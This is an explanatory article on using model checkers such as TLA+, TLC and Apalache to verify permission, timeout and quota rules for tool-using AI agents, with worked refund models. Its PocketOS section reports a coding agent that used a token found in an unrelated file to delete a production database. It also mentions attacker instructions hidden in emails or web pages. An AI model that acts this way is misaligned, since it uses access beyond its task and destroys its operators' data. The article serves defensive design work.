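# Formal verification of permission, timeout and quota designs for tool-using AI agents

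## What an agent is granted, and what a model checker does

A tool-using agent is a program in which a language model chooses calls to outside software, for example to read files, send email or make payments. Whoever sets up the agent gives it an account to work under, a list of tools, permissions for certain operations, time limits, and quotas, which are caps on its use of things like calls, money or pending requests. Together these make up the agent's grant. The rules that govern a grant form a protocol between several programs and usually at least one person, and the protocol can be wrong even when every program in it works as written. For example, a permission check can be correct when it runs but out of date by the time the agent acts, or two servers can each enforce a limit of ten calls and together let twenty through.

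Formal verification is a way of finding such faults in the design itself. An engineer writes the rules down as a finite model, and a program called a model checker searches every situation that the model can reach for one that breaks a stated requirement. (The word "model" does double duty in this subject. A *language model* is the AI system that picks the calls; a *model* with nothing in front of it is the engineer's description of the rules.)

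Such rules have many tools to govern. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers put into public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that take actions.

### The path of a tool call

Two open standards describe how agents send requests to tools and to other agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to its tools. A server offers tools with descriptions, and a client inside the agent's program calls them. MCP's maintainers released the current version on July 28, 2026, and their announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports nearly half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, lets one agent hand a task to another. As Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0*,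 the first agent gets a published description of the second, a task number and the states that the task passes through, but never sees the second agent's tools, memory or plan.

Suppose a shop's agent handles refunds, and a customer asks for $40 back. The language model's input includes a list of tools with their descriptions. The model outputs a structured request containing the name of a tool, say `issue_refund`, an order number and an amount. This request is only text, and no money has moved yet.

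The text goes to the host, the application the agent runs in. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing security policies and handling the user's authorization decisions. If the host lets the request through, one of its clients sends it to the server that offers the refund tool. The server runs its own checks and passes the request to the sink, the component that makes the action take effect. Here the sink is the payment service. The result returns along the same path and becomes part of the language model's input for the next step.

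The parts of the grant apply at different points on this path. The server identifies the account from a credential, usually a token, which is a string of characters that the server accepts as proof of who is calling. As Surapani and colleagues point out, an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a particular request.

The host and the server both help determine what an agent is permitted to do. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to control access but only recommends that a human be able to refuse a call. An agent's use of MCP therefore doesn't imply a human approval step; the host's developer has to build one. In *Designing Safe Agent Permissions*, Ugochukwu (2026) argues for granting permissions over single operations instead of whole systems, and gives an example much like the following. A refund under a threshold of, say, $50 gets a fresh token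 that is valid for that payment call, and a larger refund waits in a queue until a person approves it.

The previous edition of the standard, Model Context Protocol (2025), advises clients to implement timeouts for tool calls. When the time runs out, the client stops waiting, but this alone does not cancel a refund that has already reached the payment service.

Either the server, which must limit the rate of calls, or a gateway in front of it enforces the quota. Since the July 2026 release, a request over HTTP includes the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can count calls without reading their contents. The same release made every request self-contained, so any copy of a server can now handle any request. This makes it easy to add copies, but a quota across all of them needs a shared count.

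### PocketOS: authority wider than the task

In April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to run their bookings. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, an ABC News report (Leib, 2026), gives the account of PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool from Anysphere (*Gone in 9 seconds*, Information Age), running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It responded by deleting the storage volume that held the live database at Railway, PocketOS's infrastructure provider. The deletion took about nine seconds. On April 25 Crane published a timeline of the 30 hours of trouble up to then, and the next day he reported that the data was back, with Railway's help.

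The agent had used a token that it found in a file unrelated to its task. Somebody had created this token only to add and remove web domains, according to NDTV's *Startup Founder Claims Claude AI Agent Wiped Company's Database* (2026). Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the token covered everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offered tokens for a single project or a single environment within one. A volume that a user deleted through Railway's dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but deletion through the API (the interface for programs) took effect at once. Railway has since given the API the same delay.

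The permission system did not malfunction. The token was valid, and the API treated it like any other valid token. Abdelwahab notes that an automated deployment script would have gotten the same response. But no rule limited the token's authority to the agent's task.

### States, actions and invariants

A refund of $80 is large enough that a person has to approve it. A model of this refund needs only two variables. The approval is *pending* or *approved*, and the money is *unpaid* or *paid*. A state is the value of every variable at one moment, so there are four conceivable states. The model starts with the approval pending and the money unpaid.

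An action is a rule that defines when the model may move from one state to another and what changes when it does. This model has two actions, *Approve* and *Pay*. *Approve* can happen when the approval is pending, and changes it to approved. *Pay* can happen when the approval is approved and the money is unpaid, and changes the money to paid.

The shop wants a guarantee that no money goes out without approval. We can express this as an invariant, which is a statement that must be true in every state the model can reach. Here, the invariant is that if the refund is paid, it is approved. Only one of the four conceivable states breaks it, the one where approval is pending and the refund is paid, so the model checker has to determine whether the model can reach that state.

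A model checker checks the invariant in every state reachable from the initial states. From pending and unpaid, the only possible action is *Approve*, which leads to approved and unpaid. From there the only possible action is *Pay*, which leads to approved and paid, where no further action is possible. The invariant is true in all three of these states. This proves that it holds for this model, which a thousand successful test runs would not do.

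Suppose a developer wants faster refunds and has the host send the payment and the approval request at the same moment. In the model, *Pay* no longer requires the request to be approved. The person and the payment service now act independently, so their two steps can happen in either order. Each possible order is called an interleaving. Both interleavings end in the same state, approved and paid, so records checked later will show a refund with an approval attached. The checker also examines the intermediate states, and one step from the start it finds one that is pending and paid. It returns the steps that lead there as a counterexample, which starts at pending and unpaid and then takes *Pay*.

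A reader could have found this fault in a minute, but the number of interleavings grows quickly. Two parties that take four steps each can interleave in 70 ways, and three such parties in 34,650, and the faulty order may be one that nobody thought to try.

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and an invariant is the simplest kind. A finite sequence of steps can show that a safety property is violated, as one did here. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that every approved refund is eventually paid. No finite sequence can refute that, since the payment might still come later. The counterexample has to be an infinite run without the payment, such as one in which the person approves the refund and nothing happens afterward.

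The engineer decides whether to count that run as a real possibility. The usual way to exclude it is a fairness assumption, which in this model would say that if *Pay* stays possible, it eventually happens. That seems reasonable for a payment service that keeps retrying. The same assumption about *Approve* would mean that no human ever ignores a request, so a design that depends on it has a problem.

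### TLA+ and TLC

TLA+ is a language for writing models of this kind. Leslie Lamport invented it in the 1990s, and the letters stand for "Temporal Logic of Actions". A TLA+ specification is a logical formula that determines which sequences of states may occur. In TLA+ the core of the refund model (the correct version) and its invariant take four lines:

```
Init    == approval = "pending" /\ paid = FALSE
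Approve == approval = "pending" /\ approval' = "approved" /\ UNCHANGED paid
Pay     == approval = "approved" /\ paid = FALSE /\ paid' = TRUE /\ UNCHANGED approval
NoEarlyPayment == paid => approval = "approved"
```

The last line is the invariant. Symbol by symbol:

- `NoEarlyPayment` is a name that the engineer made up.
- `==` means "is defined as". It attaches the name to the formula on its right.
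- `paid` is a variable, true once the money has gone out.
- `=>` means "implies". The whole formula is false only when the left side is true and the right side is false, so a state in which nobody has paid anything passes automatically.
- `approval = "approved"` is a test of whether the variable `approval` has the value "approved". The single `=` compares; it does not assign a value, as it would in many programming languages.

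In the other lines `/\` means "and", and a prime mark means "in the next state", so `paid' = TRUE` means that the money has been paid out after the step. The parts without a prime are the conditions under which the action can happen. `UNCHANGED` is needed because an unmentioned variable in TLA+ does not keep its value by default. It is a nuisance to write, but, as the software blog emptysqua.re points out in its introduction to the language, it forces the engineer to consider what each action does to the whole state.

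TLC, the model checker for TLA+, starts from all the initial states and computes every state that can follow. It stores a compact fingerprint of each state it has seen to avoid exploring it twice. Because the search is breadth-first, the counterexample TLC returns for a broken invariant is normally among the shortest, which makes the design easier to debug.

The search can finish only if the number of states is finite, so the engineer often has to set a bound, a limit on the size of the model searched. The example on emptysqua.re is a puzzle about a can of black and white beans. The can may start with any number of beans, so there are infinitely many initial states. With a bound of at most three beans of each color at the start, there are 15 initial states and 17 states in all, and TLC can check every one. A bound for an agent system would more likely be two agents or twelve operations.

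### What the check is about

The refund model leaves out the reasons for a refund. *Pay* requires approval whether the language model interpreted the customer's email correctly, misread it, or followed an instruction that a fraudster hid in it. The method therefore verifies the rules around the agent. In the refund model, the agent can make arbitrary requests, so the result holds whatever the language model outputs, provided that the real payment service enforces the same condition. Surapani and colleagues take a similar approach to building these systems and do not treat the planning agent as an inherently trusted decision-maker. Because the refund model omits reasons, the invariant still holds when a person approves a refund that the shop should never have paid.

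The PocketOS deletion falls on both sides of this line. According to Information Age, Crane said that the agent had explicit safety rules in its project configuration. Those rules were text for the language model to read, so a model of the machinery would not include them as constraints. It would include the token's authority and the fact that the API deletes immediately. Given these and an invariant that a staging task never destroys production data, a checker would reach a counterexample in only a step or two: the agent picks up the token, then deletes the volume. But the engineer would have had to write down the authority that the token really carried. A model based on the token's intended use, adding and removing domains, would have passed the check.

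## Modelling an agent and its limits, with a worked example

Before running the checker, the engineer has to decide how much authority the PocketOS token has in the model, what the agent may request, what can happen to a message in transit, how finely to divide the steps, and which details to leave out.

### The language model as a source of arbitrary requests

Nobody can write a small, exact model of what a language model will do next, since its output depends on everything in its input, including what its tools have just returned. The usual solution is to assume that, at every step, the language model may request any call the rules allow, with no limit on repeats, or nothing at all. *Can Formal Methods Apply to Agent Security?*, by joe-b-security, describes the language model as a process that can return any string at every step. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls it a *non-deterministic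 oracle*. "Non-deterministic" means that the engineer leaves open which of several steps comes next, and the checker follows all of them. The checker uses no probabilities, so a request that the language model would make once in a million runs counts as much as one it makes every day.

PlusCal, a notation that looks more like an ordinary program and translates into TLA+, expresses a nondeterministic choice as `either ... or`. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this construct for the decisions of language models in a system that writes and repairs coordination protocols for groups of agents. If a reviewing agent may approve a draft or ask for revisions, TLC explores both branches under every schedule of the other agents, even if the language model would nearly always approve.

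A result of this kind doesn't depend on which language model the agent runs, so it still holds after the model is upgraded. *LACUNA* (2026) makes the same choice for a system in which a language model writes pieces of a program and a compiler checks each piece before it runs. Its threat model treats the language model as potentially *byzantine*, a distributed-computing term for a component that may behave in any way, including maliciously. The main concern is accidental error, but the guarantees also hold if the model behaves maliciously.

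"Any call that the rules allow" has to mean any call that the machinery lets through, as with the PocketOS token.

Calls also have arguments, and an amount or a piece of text has too many possible values for a finite model, so the engineer keeps only the distinctions that the rules depend on. If the shop's host treats refunds under $50 differently from larger ones, the amount can be a variable with two values, *small* and *large*. If the shop then limits the agent's refunds to $200 a day, two values are no longer enough, because the model has to add up the amounts. Rules can also depend on where data came from. One of joe-b-security's examples is that untrusted input must never become an argument to a tool that can write. A model of this rule would mark each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and ignore its contents.

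Giving the agent this much freedom in the model produces some counterexamples that depend on requests no real language model would make. joe-b-security finds the approach almost too conservative for this reason, and expects it to be hard in practice to tell a genuine flaw from an artifact of the model. I think this objection is weak for permissions and quotas, because those rules exist for the occasions when the agent goes wrong, and an agent that has just read a hostile web page may well make a request it would never make otherwise. The objection is stronger for liveness. If the language model may stay silent forever, no requirement that a task eventually finishes can hold, so the engineer has to assume something about the language model's behavior to get a useful answer.

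### Protocol, environment and adversary

Events outside the agent can also change the system's state. In *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turn the text of agent standards such as MCP and A2A into TLA+ models and label every action as protocol, environment or adversary. Protocol actions are steps the standard provides for. Environment actions are events not intended as attacks, such as a token expiring. Adversary actions are those available to an attacker, such as planting instructions in a web page or exaggerating the abilities an agent advertises. Where the text of a standard allows two readings, the model includes both as alternative branches.

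Lost and delayed messages need the most thought of all the environment actions. A model can keep a record of messages in flight, which have been sent but not yet received. Delay then requires no clock, because delivery is an action that can happen at any time while the message is in flight, and every possible delay corresponds to some order of steps. Loss can be an action that removes the message, or just a run in which delivery never happens. A timeout can likewise fire at any moment while the call is pending, so a design that passes is safe whether the timeout is one second or an hour.

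The clockless approach also allows some timings that cannot occur. Suppose the payment service rejects any request more than ten seconds old, and the host waits thirty seconds before timing out. No refund can then go through after its timeout, but the checker will report that one can until the engineer adds the ten-second rule to the model.

Separating the kinds of action makes it clearer what a design can guarantee. Wayne's *Modeling Adversaries with TLA+* calls the parts the designer controls the *machine* and everything else the *world*. The machine in its example is a controller for a number between 0 and 10. It moves the number one step at a time toward a goal range of 2 to 4, and TLC confirms that the number eventually enters the range and stays there. Wayne then adds a world that can set the number to anything at any step. No controller can then keep the number in range, not even one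 that jumps straight to the goal, because the world can always move it out. The machine's own steps still never take the number out of the range, which is a narrower property. For an agent's grant, the counterpart would be something like "the host never sends a call without a free unit of quota". That can hold whatever the network does, whereas "every refund gets paid" also depends on the network.

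The separation is easy to get wrong. Wayne also used TLC to check that the number settles down if the world interferes only finitely often, and the check passed. Markus Kuppe, the head developer of TLC, then pointed out that the world could set the number to any value, including the one the machine was about to choose, so every step of the machine also counted as a step of the world. Because the machine never stops, the condition "the world interferes only finitely often" was never true, so the implication would have passed with any conclusion. Wayne's corrected version excludes the machine's steps from the world's.

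Wayne models an attacker inside the system as a participant who can do everything the others can, plus some extra actions. In a ring of nodes that pass a signal along, the attacker can start sending the signal without having received it. If the attacker sits just before the leader, the signal gets back to the leader before it has gone around the ring. But the attacker in this model cannot refuse to pass a signal on, so with suitable fairness assumptions every node still receives it eventually, even if all the nodes are attackers.

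A formal model that lets a tool-using agent make arbitrary requests already covers a good part of that list. From the host's side, an agent controlled by a fraudster's email is an agent that makes unwelcome requests. The model needs separate adversary actions only for powers the agent lacks, such as forging an approval.

The labels also help readers tell whether a counterexample requires an attack. In their MCP model, Zheng and colleagues found a run in which a session opens and closes but its credential stays valid. The run contains no adversary action, so this can happen in normal use. In their A2A model, one agent passes a capability to another, and the defect appears only when an adversary step passes it on beyond what the second agent was granted.

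### Several processes, and the size of a step

When several agents share a system, each becomes a process that tracks its position in its own sequence of steps, and the checker interleaves their steps. Xia and colleagues write one PlusCal process per agent, for groups of three to seven agents. The agents share locks, which let only one agent use a resource at a time, and exchange messages through queues. Each extra process tends to multiply the number of states.

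Modelling even a single agent can require several processes, because a timer, a human approver and a running program all act without waiting for the agent. *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) models coding agents whose terminal stays open between commands. It uses four processes: the agent, the running program, one that types the agent's keystrokes, and one that watches the program and may interrupt it. The program may exit between any two steps. Yang and colleagues wanted to prevent a race that occurred in one of their tests, when a database script paused for input after the agent had already queued a command to change directory. The terminal delivered the queued command as the answer, and the script rebuilt the database. TLC and a second checker explored every interleaving of the four processes. The protocol violated five of its seven properties without the ordering rules that Yang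 and colleagues designed, and none with them.

The engineer also has to decide how much happens in one step. Nothing else can occur in the middle of a TLA+ action. If a single action in the model checks that a unit of quota is free and takes it, but the real server uses two separate database queries, the model leaves out a race in which two agents both see the same free unit.

Steps that are too small cause the opposite problem. An agent waiting for either an approval or a rejection should take whichever arrives. Some of the protocols that a language model wrote for Xia and colleagues split this into two steps, so the agent first committed to one message and then waited for it, possibly forever, while the other sat in its queue. Seven of the 29 repair attempts in their experiments dealt with this fault, and the fix was to have the agent choose and receive the message in a single step.

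### What to leave out

A reasonable rule is to keep a variable only if it affects whether some action can happen or whether the property holds. This excludes the wording of the customer's email and the language model's reasoning. Xia and colleagues leave out the meaning and quality of the agents' work. They also leave out liveness, because a reviewer may legitimately reject a draft any number of times, so correct protocols would fail a requirement that every run terminates.

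A model can also be smaller than the real system. The MCP model of Zheng and colleagues has three sessions, three tools and eight messages, with at most twelve operations in a run. When they combine MCP with another protocol, they sometimes reduce the MCP side to one session or one tool response. They argue that larger numbers add more interleavings of the same sort, which aren't needed to show the defects they report. This is sound for defects, since a counterexample with three sessions is still a counterexample in a system with three thousand, but a property that passed in the small model could still fail in a larger one.

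A bound can also distort a model's behavior without anyone noticing. Xia and colleagues allow three messages in each queue by default and make this limit an invariant. If a fourth message can arrive, TLC reports a violation instead of leaving out the runs in which it does.

The riskiest omissions are those an engineer makes to get the checker to finish. On some of the hardest tasks, TLC ran out of time, and the repairs included lowering queue limits and simplifying retries. Xia and colleagues warn that the guarantee then applies to the simplified protocol, which may lack behavior the task requires. Simplifying retries is a bad idea in a model of quotas and timeouts, as the refund example below shows.

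### One state per agent, per task or per call

According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, the states in a model of an agent cover things like task progress, memory and tool-call history, and are labelled with facts such as "authenticated" or "budget exceeded". Models differ in what they attach states to.

The most direct design is one state machine for the whole agent. Each state records what the agent is doing, such as calling a certain tool, writing to memory or waiting for a person. Several arrows can leave the same state because the language model can choose what to do next. This design suits rules about order, such as "no deletion without an earlier approval". It also fits an agent's log, because each entry corresponds to a step of the machine. But the machine is in only one state at a time. If that state records only the latest event, it is the same whether the agent has one call running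 or two identical ones.

*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) uses two models. The host-agent model lists eight components, including the outside agents and tools, a registry of what each can do, a core that contains the language model and works out what the user wants, an orchestrator that splits the task into subtasks, and a communication layer that sends the subtasks out. The task-lifecycle model follows one subtask. If nothing fails, the subtask goes from *created* to *ready*, *dispatching*, *in progress* and *completed*, stopping at *awaiting dependency* if it needs the result of another subtask. After a failure, it passes through *failed* to *retry scheduled* or *fallback selected*, or ends in *error*. A user or an outside service can also cancel it.

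Allegrini and colleagues state 30 properties of these models in temporal logic, a notation for what always or eventually happens. One is that a subtask may enter the *completed* state only from *in progress*. They leave deriving such models from code and checking them for violations to future work.

The lifecycle model handles dependencies, failures and retries, which a machine built from the agent's latest event does not, but it would still miss a double refund. Suppose the refund call times out and the host tries again. The subtask goes from *in progress* to *failed*, *retry scheduled*, *dispatching*, *in progress* and then *completed*. All 14 of the lifecycle properties hold in this run. They also hold if the first attempt was only slow and the payment service pays both refunds, because the model tracks the state of the subtask and does not record the outcome of the first attempt. To catch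 this, a model needs a state for each call and a record of what took effect at the sink.

### A late call

Take the $40 refund again, which is small enough to need no approval. The shop sets a quota of one refund per order, so the host has one unit to spend. It takes the unit when it sends a refund call. If no answer arrives in time, it treats the call as failed and returns the unit, so that the agent can try again. The model has two calls, and each is in one of five conditions:

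- *new*: the host has not sent it.
- *pending*: it is in flight and the host is waiting for it.
- *expired*: it is in flight but the host has stopped waiting.
- *done*: it took effect while it was pending.
- *late*: it took effect after it had expired.

In TLA+ the model looks like this:

```
Init       == free = 1 /\ status = [i \in {1, 2} |-> "new"]

Request(i) == status[i] = "new" /\ free = 1
              /\ free' = 0
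              /\ status' = [status EXCEPT ![i] = "pending"]

Timeout(i) == status[i] = "pending"
              /\ free' = 1
              /\ status' = [status EXCEPT ![i] = "expired"]

Land(i)    == status[i] \in {"pending", "expired"}
              /\ UNCHANGED free
              /\ status' = [status EXCEPT ![i] =
                   IF status[i] = "pending" THEN "done" ELSE "late"]

Next       == \E i \in {1, 2} : Request(i) \/ Timeout(i) \/ Land(i)

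AtMostOne  == ~(status[1] \in {"done", "late"} /\ status[2] \in {"done", "late"})
```

`free` is the number of free units, and `status[i]` is the condition of call *i*. The `EXCEPT` expression means that only call *i* changes. `\in` means "is one of", `\/` means "or", `~` means "not" and `\E` means "for some". `Next` defines the possible steps, in which the host requests some call *i*, the call times out, or it lands. *Request* and *Timeout* are protocol actions, while *Land* depends on the environment. `AtMostOne` is the invariant that the two calls have not both taken effect.

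*Land* applies to expired calls as well as pending ones, as in real systems. Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends, but does not require, that a server stop work on a request when the client cancels it. A cancellation can also arrive after the server has finished, in which case the protocol advises the client to ignore any response. A host that follows this advice discards the message that would have revealed the payment. According to Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation*, the standard's Ruby software kit does not forcibly stop a tool, so the tool has to check for the cancellation and stop itself. Agents that run shell commands have a similar problem. When Yang and colleagues tested eight programs that launch such commands, Codex CLI returned control to the agent after 10 seconds, and Claude Code moved the command into the background after 120 seconds.

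TLC finds a violation after five steps:

| Step | Free units | Call 1 | Call 2 | Refunds paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | new | new | 0 |
| Request 1 | 0 | pending | new | 0 |
| Timeout 1 | 1 | expired | new | 0 |
| Request 2 | 0 | expired | pending | 0 |
| Land 1 | 0 | late | pending | 1 |
| Land 2 | 0 | late | done | 2 |

The customer has received $80. The host never sent a call without a free unit and never had more than one pending call. The fault is in *Timeout*, which returns the unit although the call that took it can still spend money.

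The model's states can be counted by hand. Two calls with five conditions each make 25 combinations. In every reachable state, the number of free units plus the number of calls that are *pending* or *done* equals 1. The sum starts at 1, *Request* and *Timeout* each raise one part by one and lower the other by one, and *Land* changes neither part. At most one call can therefore be *pending* or *done*, which rules out four combinations and leaves 21. The conditions of the calls determine the number of free units, so each remaining combination is exactly one state.

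All 21 are reachable. In each of them, at least one call is *new*, *expired* or *late*. Bring that call to its condition first, which leaves the unit free, and then move the other call to wherever it needs to be. In the grid below, a dash marks a combination that the model can't reach:

| Call 1 \ Call 2 | new | pending | expired | done | late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **new** | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
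| **pending** | safe | – | safe | – | safe |
| **expired** | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| **done** | safe | – | safe | – | violation |
| **late** | safe | safe | safe | violation | violation |

A state violates the invariant when each call is either *done* or *late*. That gives four combinations, but the model can't reach the one in which both are *done*, so 3 of the 21 states violate the invariant.

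The grid also shows why no counterexample is shorter. A call needs two steps to become *done* (Request, Land) and three to become *late* (Request, Timeout, Land). The shortest violation has one *done* call and one *late* call, so it takes five steps. All sixteen states within four steps of the start are safe. If the engineer had left out timeouts to simplify the model, it would have had only five states, none of them a violation.

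### Two repairs

The counterexample can still occur if the host checks whether the refund has gone through before it lets the agent retry. The host checks, correctly finds no payment, and sends call 2 while call 1 is still on its way. The check does block the order of events in which call 1 lands between its timeout and the second request.

The design can be repaired by having the sink apply only calls that are still pending. In the model, *Land* then requires `status[i] = "pending"`, and the payment service refuses an expired call when it arrives. No call can become *late*, so there are 16 combinations. The same four are unreachable as before, which leaves 12 states. A violation would now require both calls to be *done*, which is one of the four unreachable combinations. The repair relies on the sink checking the status and making the payment in one indivisible step, because a timeout between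 the two would allow the double refund again. It also relies on the sink having the current status. In the model it always does, because *Timeout* and *Land* use the same variable, but in a real system the host and the payment service are separate programs, and somebody has to build a way for them to share the status.

The other repair changes *Timeout* and requires no change to the payment service. The call still expires, but the host no longer frees the unit, so `free' = 1` becomes `UNCHANGED free`. Whichever call goes first holds the unit permanently, and the other never leaves the *new* state. The model then has nine states, the initial one and four for each call that might go first. At most one call ever leaves the host, so at most one can take effect.

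But suppose the network loses call 1. The host waits, the call expires, and the unit is never returned, so the host can't send call 2 and the customer gets nothing. This is a liveness failure, so `AtMostOne` cannot detect it. The engineer can instead check the property "if call 1 never lands, the host eventually sends call 2". This check assumes fairness for *Request* and *Timeout*, which includes assuming that the agent retries, but not for *Land*, since the network may lose a call. The property holds when the check is at the sink but fails when the unit is kept after a timeout. The counterexample is Request 1, Timeout 1 and then no further steps.

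Neither repair guarantees that the customer gets paid. With the check at the sink, both calls can expire before they arrive, and the payment service then refuses both. Keeping the unit can still be the better choice where a duplicate payment is much worse than a missing one, if someone can find out what happened to the lost call and release the unit by hand. A larger quota makes it harder to notice that units need releasing. If the host allowed ten pending calls and returned a unit only when an answer came, the agent would keep working through nine lost calls and stop at the tenth, perhaps weeks after the first.

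## How the model checkers work and what each can answer

The late-call model with two calls has 21 states, few enough to lay out in a grid. Real designs have more states, and some depend on money, time or failure rates, which are hard to represent in a list of states. Model checkers differ in which models they accept, how they search and what they return. TLC, which visits states one at a time, is the easiest to follow.

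### Searching state by state

TLC keeps a queue of states that it still has to examine and a set of states that it has already met. TLA+'s *Model-Checking Safety Properties*, a tutorial on building such a checker, explains the search, which goes roughly like this:

```
check the invariant in every initial state
put the initial states in the queue and in the visited set
while the queue is not empty:
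    take the first state s out of the queue
    for every state t that one action can reach from s:
        if t is not in the visited set:
            add t to the visited set, with s as its predecessor
            if t breaks the invariant: return the path that leads to t
            put t at the end of the queue
report that the invariant holds
```

In the late-call model, the search starts from the state in which both calls are new. The two possible requests lead to two further states, and those lead to four more:

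| Steps from the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States first met | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Two of the four states at five steps violate the invariant, and so does the only state at six steps, in which both calls are late. TLC adds new states to the back of the queue, so it examines every state at one distance from the start before any farther away. It therefore first reaches each state by a shortest route, and no violation is closer to the start than the first one it finds. A checker that followed one path to the end before trying the next could return the six-step run instead.

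*Model Checking TLA+ Specifications* (Yu, Manolios and Lamport, 1999) explains that TLC's visited set stores only a 64-bit fingerprint of each state, with a pointer to the state's predecessor. A fingerprint can't be turned back into a state, so TLC follows the pointers back to the start and then reruns the actions forward to recover the trace. According to the paper, TLC is guaranteed to find a shortest trace only when it uses a single worker thread. Several workers are faster, but one can get ahead and find a violation with a longer trace first.

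TLC also stops at any state that has no next step and reports a deadlock. In the late-call model it would do this after two steps, because once call 1 has landed on time, the unit is spent and nothing more can happen. That run has just finished, so the engineer has to turn off deadlock detection for TLC to reach the double refund. In a model of two agents that exchange messages, the same report could mean that each agent is waiting for the other.

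Checking liveness requires a different search because a violation is an infinite run. TLC looks for a path into a loop in which the required event never happens, and returns the path and the loop.

### How the number of states grows

If the host can make up to *n* calls for the same refund, still with one unit of quota, the invariant becomes that no two calls have both taken effect.

As before, at most one call can be *pending* or *done*. If there is no such call, each of the *n* calls is *new*, *expired* or *late*, which gives 3^n states. If there is one, it can be any of the *n* calls and in either of two conditions, and each of the others is in one of three, which gives 2n·3^(n−1) states. All of these are reachable, by the same argument as for two calls. The total is

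3^n + 2n·3^(n−1).

Two calls give 9 + 12 = 21 states, ten give 452,709, and twenty give about 50 billion, so doubling the calls from ten to twenty multiplies the states by about 110,000. *Alloy* (Jackson, 2019) describes this "state explosion" as typical of designs with components that run in parallel.

Fifty billion fingerprints take up 400 gigabytes, not counting pointers. TLC can move data to disk, but *TLC Model Checker*, an overview based on a thesis by Markus Kuppe, warns that it slows down significantly once the visited set no longer fits in memory, and mentions a check that ran for several weeks. Fingerprints also become less reliable. If they behave like random numbers, about 68 pairs among 50 billion states will share a fingerprint. TLC then treats the second state in a pair as already visited and skips it.

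But TLC can find the double refund without visiting all 50 billion states, because the shortest violation is five steps from the start however many calls there are. With twenty calls, only 5,591 states are within five steps. A full search is necessary only when the property is true. In the design where the payment service refuses expired calls, no call can be *late*, and the same counting gives (n+1)·2^n states, or about 22 million for twenty calls. TLC has to visit all of them before it can report a pass.

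The count falls much further if the calls are interchangeable. Nothing in the late-call model depends on which call is which, so the checker needs to consider only how many are in each condition. Suppose none is *pending* or *done*. If *a* calls are new, the number of expired ones can be anything from 0 to n−a, and the rest are late. Adding up these n−a+1 possibilities for every *a* from 0 to *n* gives 1 + 2 + … + (n+1) = (n+1)(n+2)/2. If one call is *pending* or *done*, the other n−1 can divide up in n(n+1)/2 ways, and the two conditions double this to n(n+1). The sum of the two cases is

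(n+1)(n+2)/2 + n(n+1) = (n+1)(3n+2)/2.

| Calls | States, calls told apart | States, calls interchangeable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 12 |
| 10 | 452,709 | 176 |
| 20 | 49,977,243,081 | 651 |

This technique is called symmetry reduction. In TLC the engineer declares a set of values to be interchangeable, and the checker treats states that differ only in the order of those values as the same state. To do this it compares all the possible orders, and twenty calls have more than 10^18 of them, so for a large *n* it is better to write the model with counters ("three calls expired"). A manual quoted in *Symmetry and Liveness* (2015), a thread on the TLA+ discussion group, also advises against using symmetry when checking liveness in TLC, because it is hard to tell whether the result will be correct. Merging states can also hide a fault if the calls aren't really interchangeable, for example if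 one of them belongs to an agent with priority.

### Turning a run into a formula

Apalache, another checker for TLA+, doesn't visit states one by one. It writes the question "can a run of *k* steps break the invariant?" as a single formula, and passes the formula to Z3, a solver from Microsoft Research. In slightly simplified notation, the formula in Apalache's *Running the Tool* is:

```
Init(s0) /\ Next(s0, s1) /\ Next(s1, s2) /\ ... /\ Next(s_(k-1), s_k)
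         /\ (~Inv(s0) \/ ~Inv(s1) \/ ... \/ ~Inv(s_k))
```

Each `s` is a separate copy of all the model's variables. The first line requires `s0` to be an initial state and each later copy to follow from the one before by some action, so that the copies form a real run. The second line requires the invariant to be false in at least one copy. If the solver finds values that make the whole formula true, those values are the counterexample. If no such values exist, no run of *k* steps breaks the invariant.

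For the late-call model with two calls, the formula has no solution for k = 4 but has one for k = 5, and the double refund appears in that solution's values for the six copies of `free` and `status`. With twenty calls, the five-step formula has 126 values (six copies of 21), which the solver can handle without listing any states.

A pass from Apalache only covers runs up to a chosen length, which is ten steps by default. That would be enough here, because two calls can take at most six steps in total. It would be too short for an agent that starts with ten units of quota and loses one with each lost call, because that agent takes far more than ten steps to get stuck.

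The advantage of a solver is clearest with numbers. The documentation for Quint, a modelling language that works with both tools, explains in *Model Checkers* that TLC can't pick a number from all the integers, so the engineer has to supply a short list, such as 1, 2, 100 and 999. For the shop's limit of $200 a day, TLC would therefore check only a few sample refunds. Apalache can leave the amount open and have Z3 look for any amount that breaks the rule. But it's hard to predict how long a solver will take. Andrew Helwer (2026), in *The changing role of finite-state model checking*, describes "performance cliffs", where a simple change to a formula turns a check that took under a second into one that times out.

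Alloy also searches with a solver, but its models consist mainly of relations, such as which agent holds which permission or which data went into which message. The engineer sets a scope, which limits how many objects of each kind may exist, and the solver looks for an arrangement within that scope that breaks the stated rule. Alloy uses a SAT solver, which works only on true-or-false variables, while Z3 is an SMT solver, which can also handle numbers and other kinds of data.

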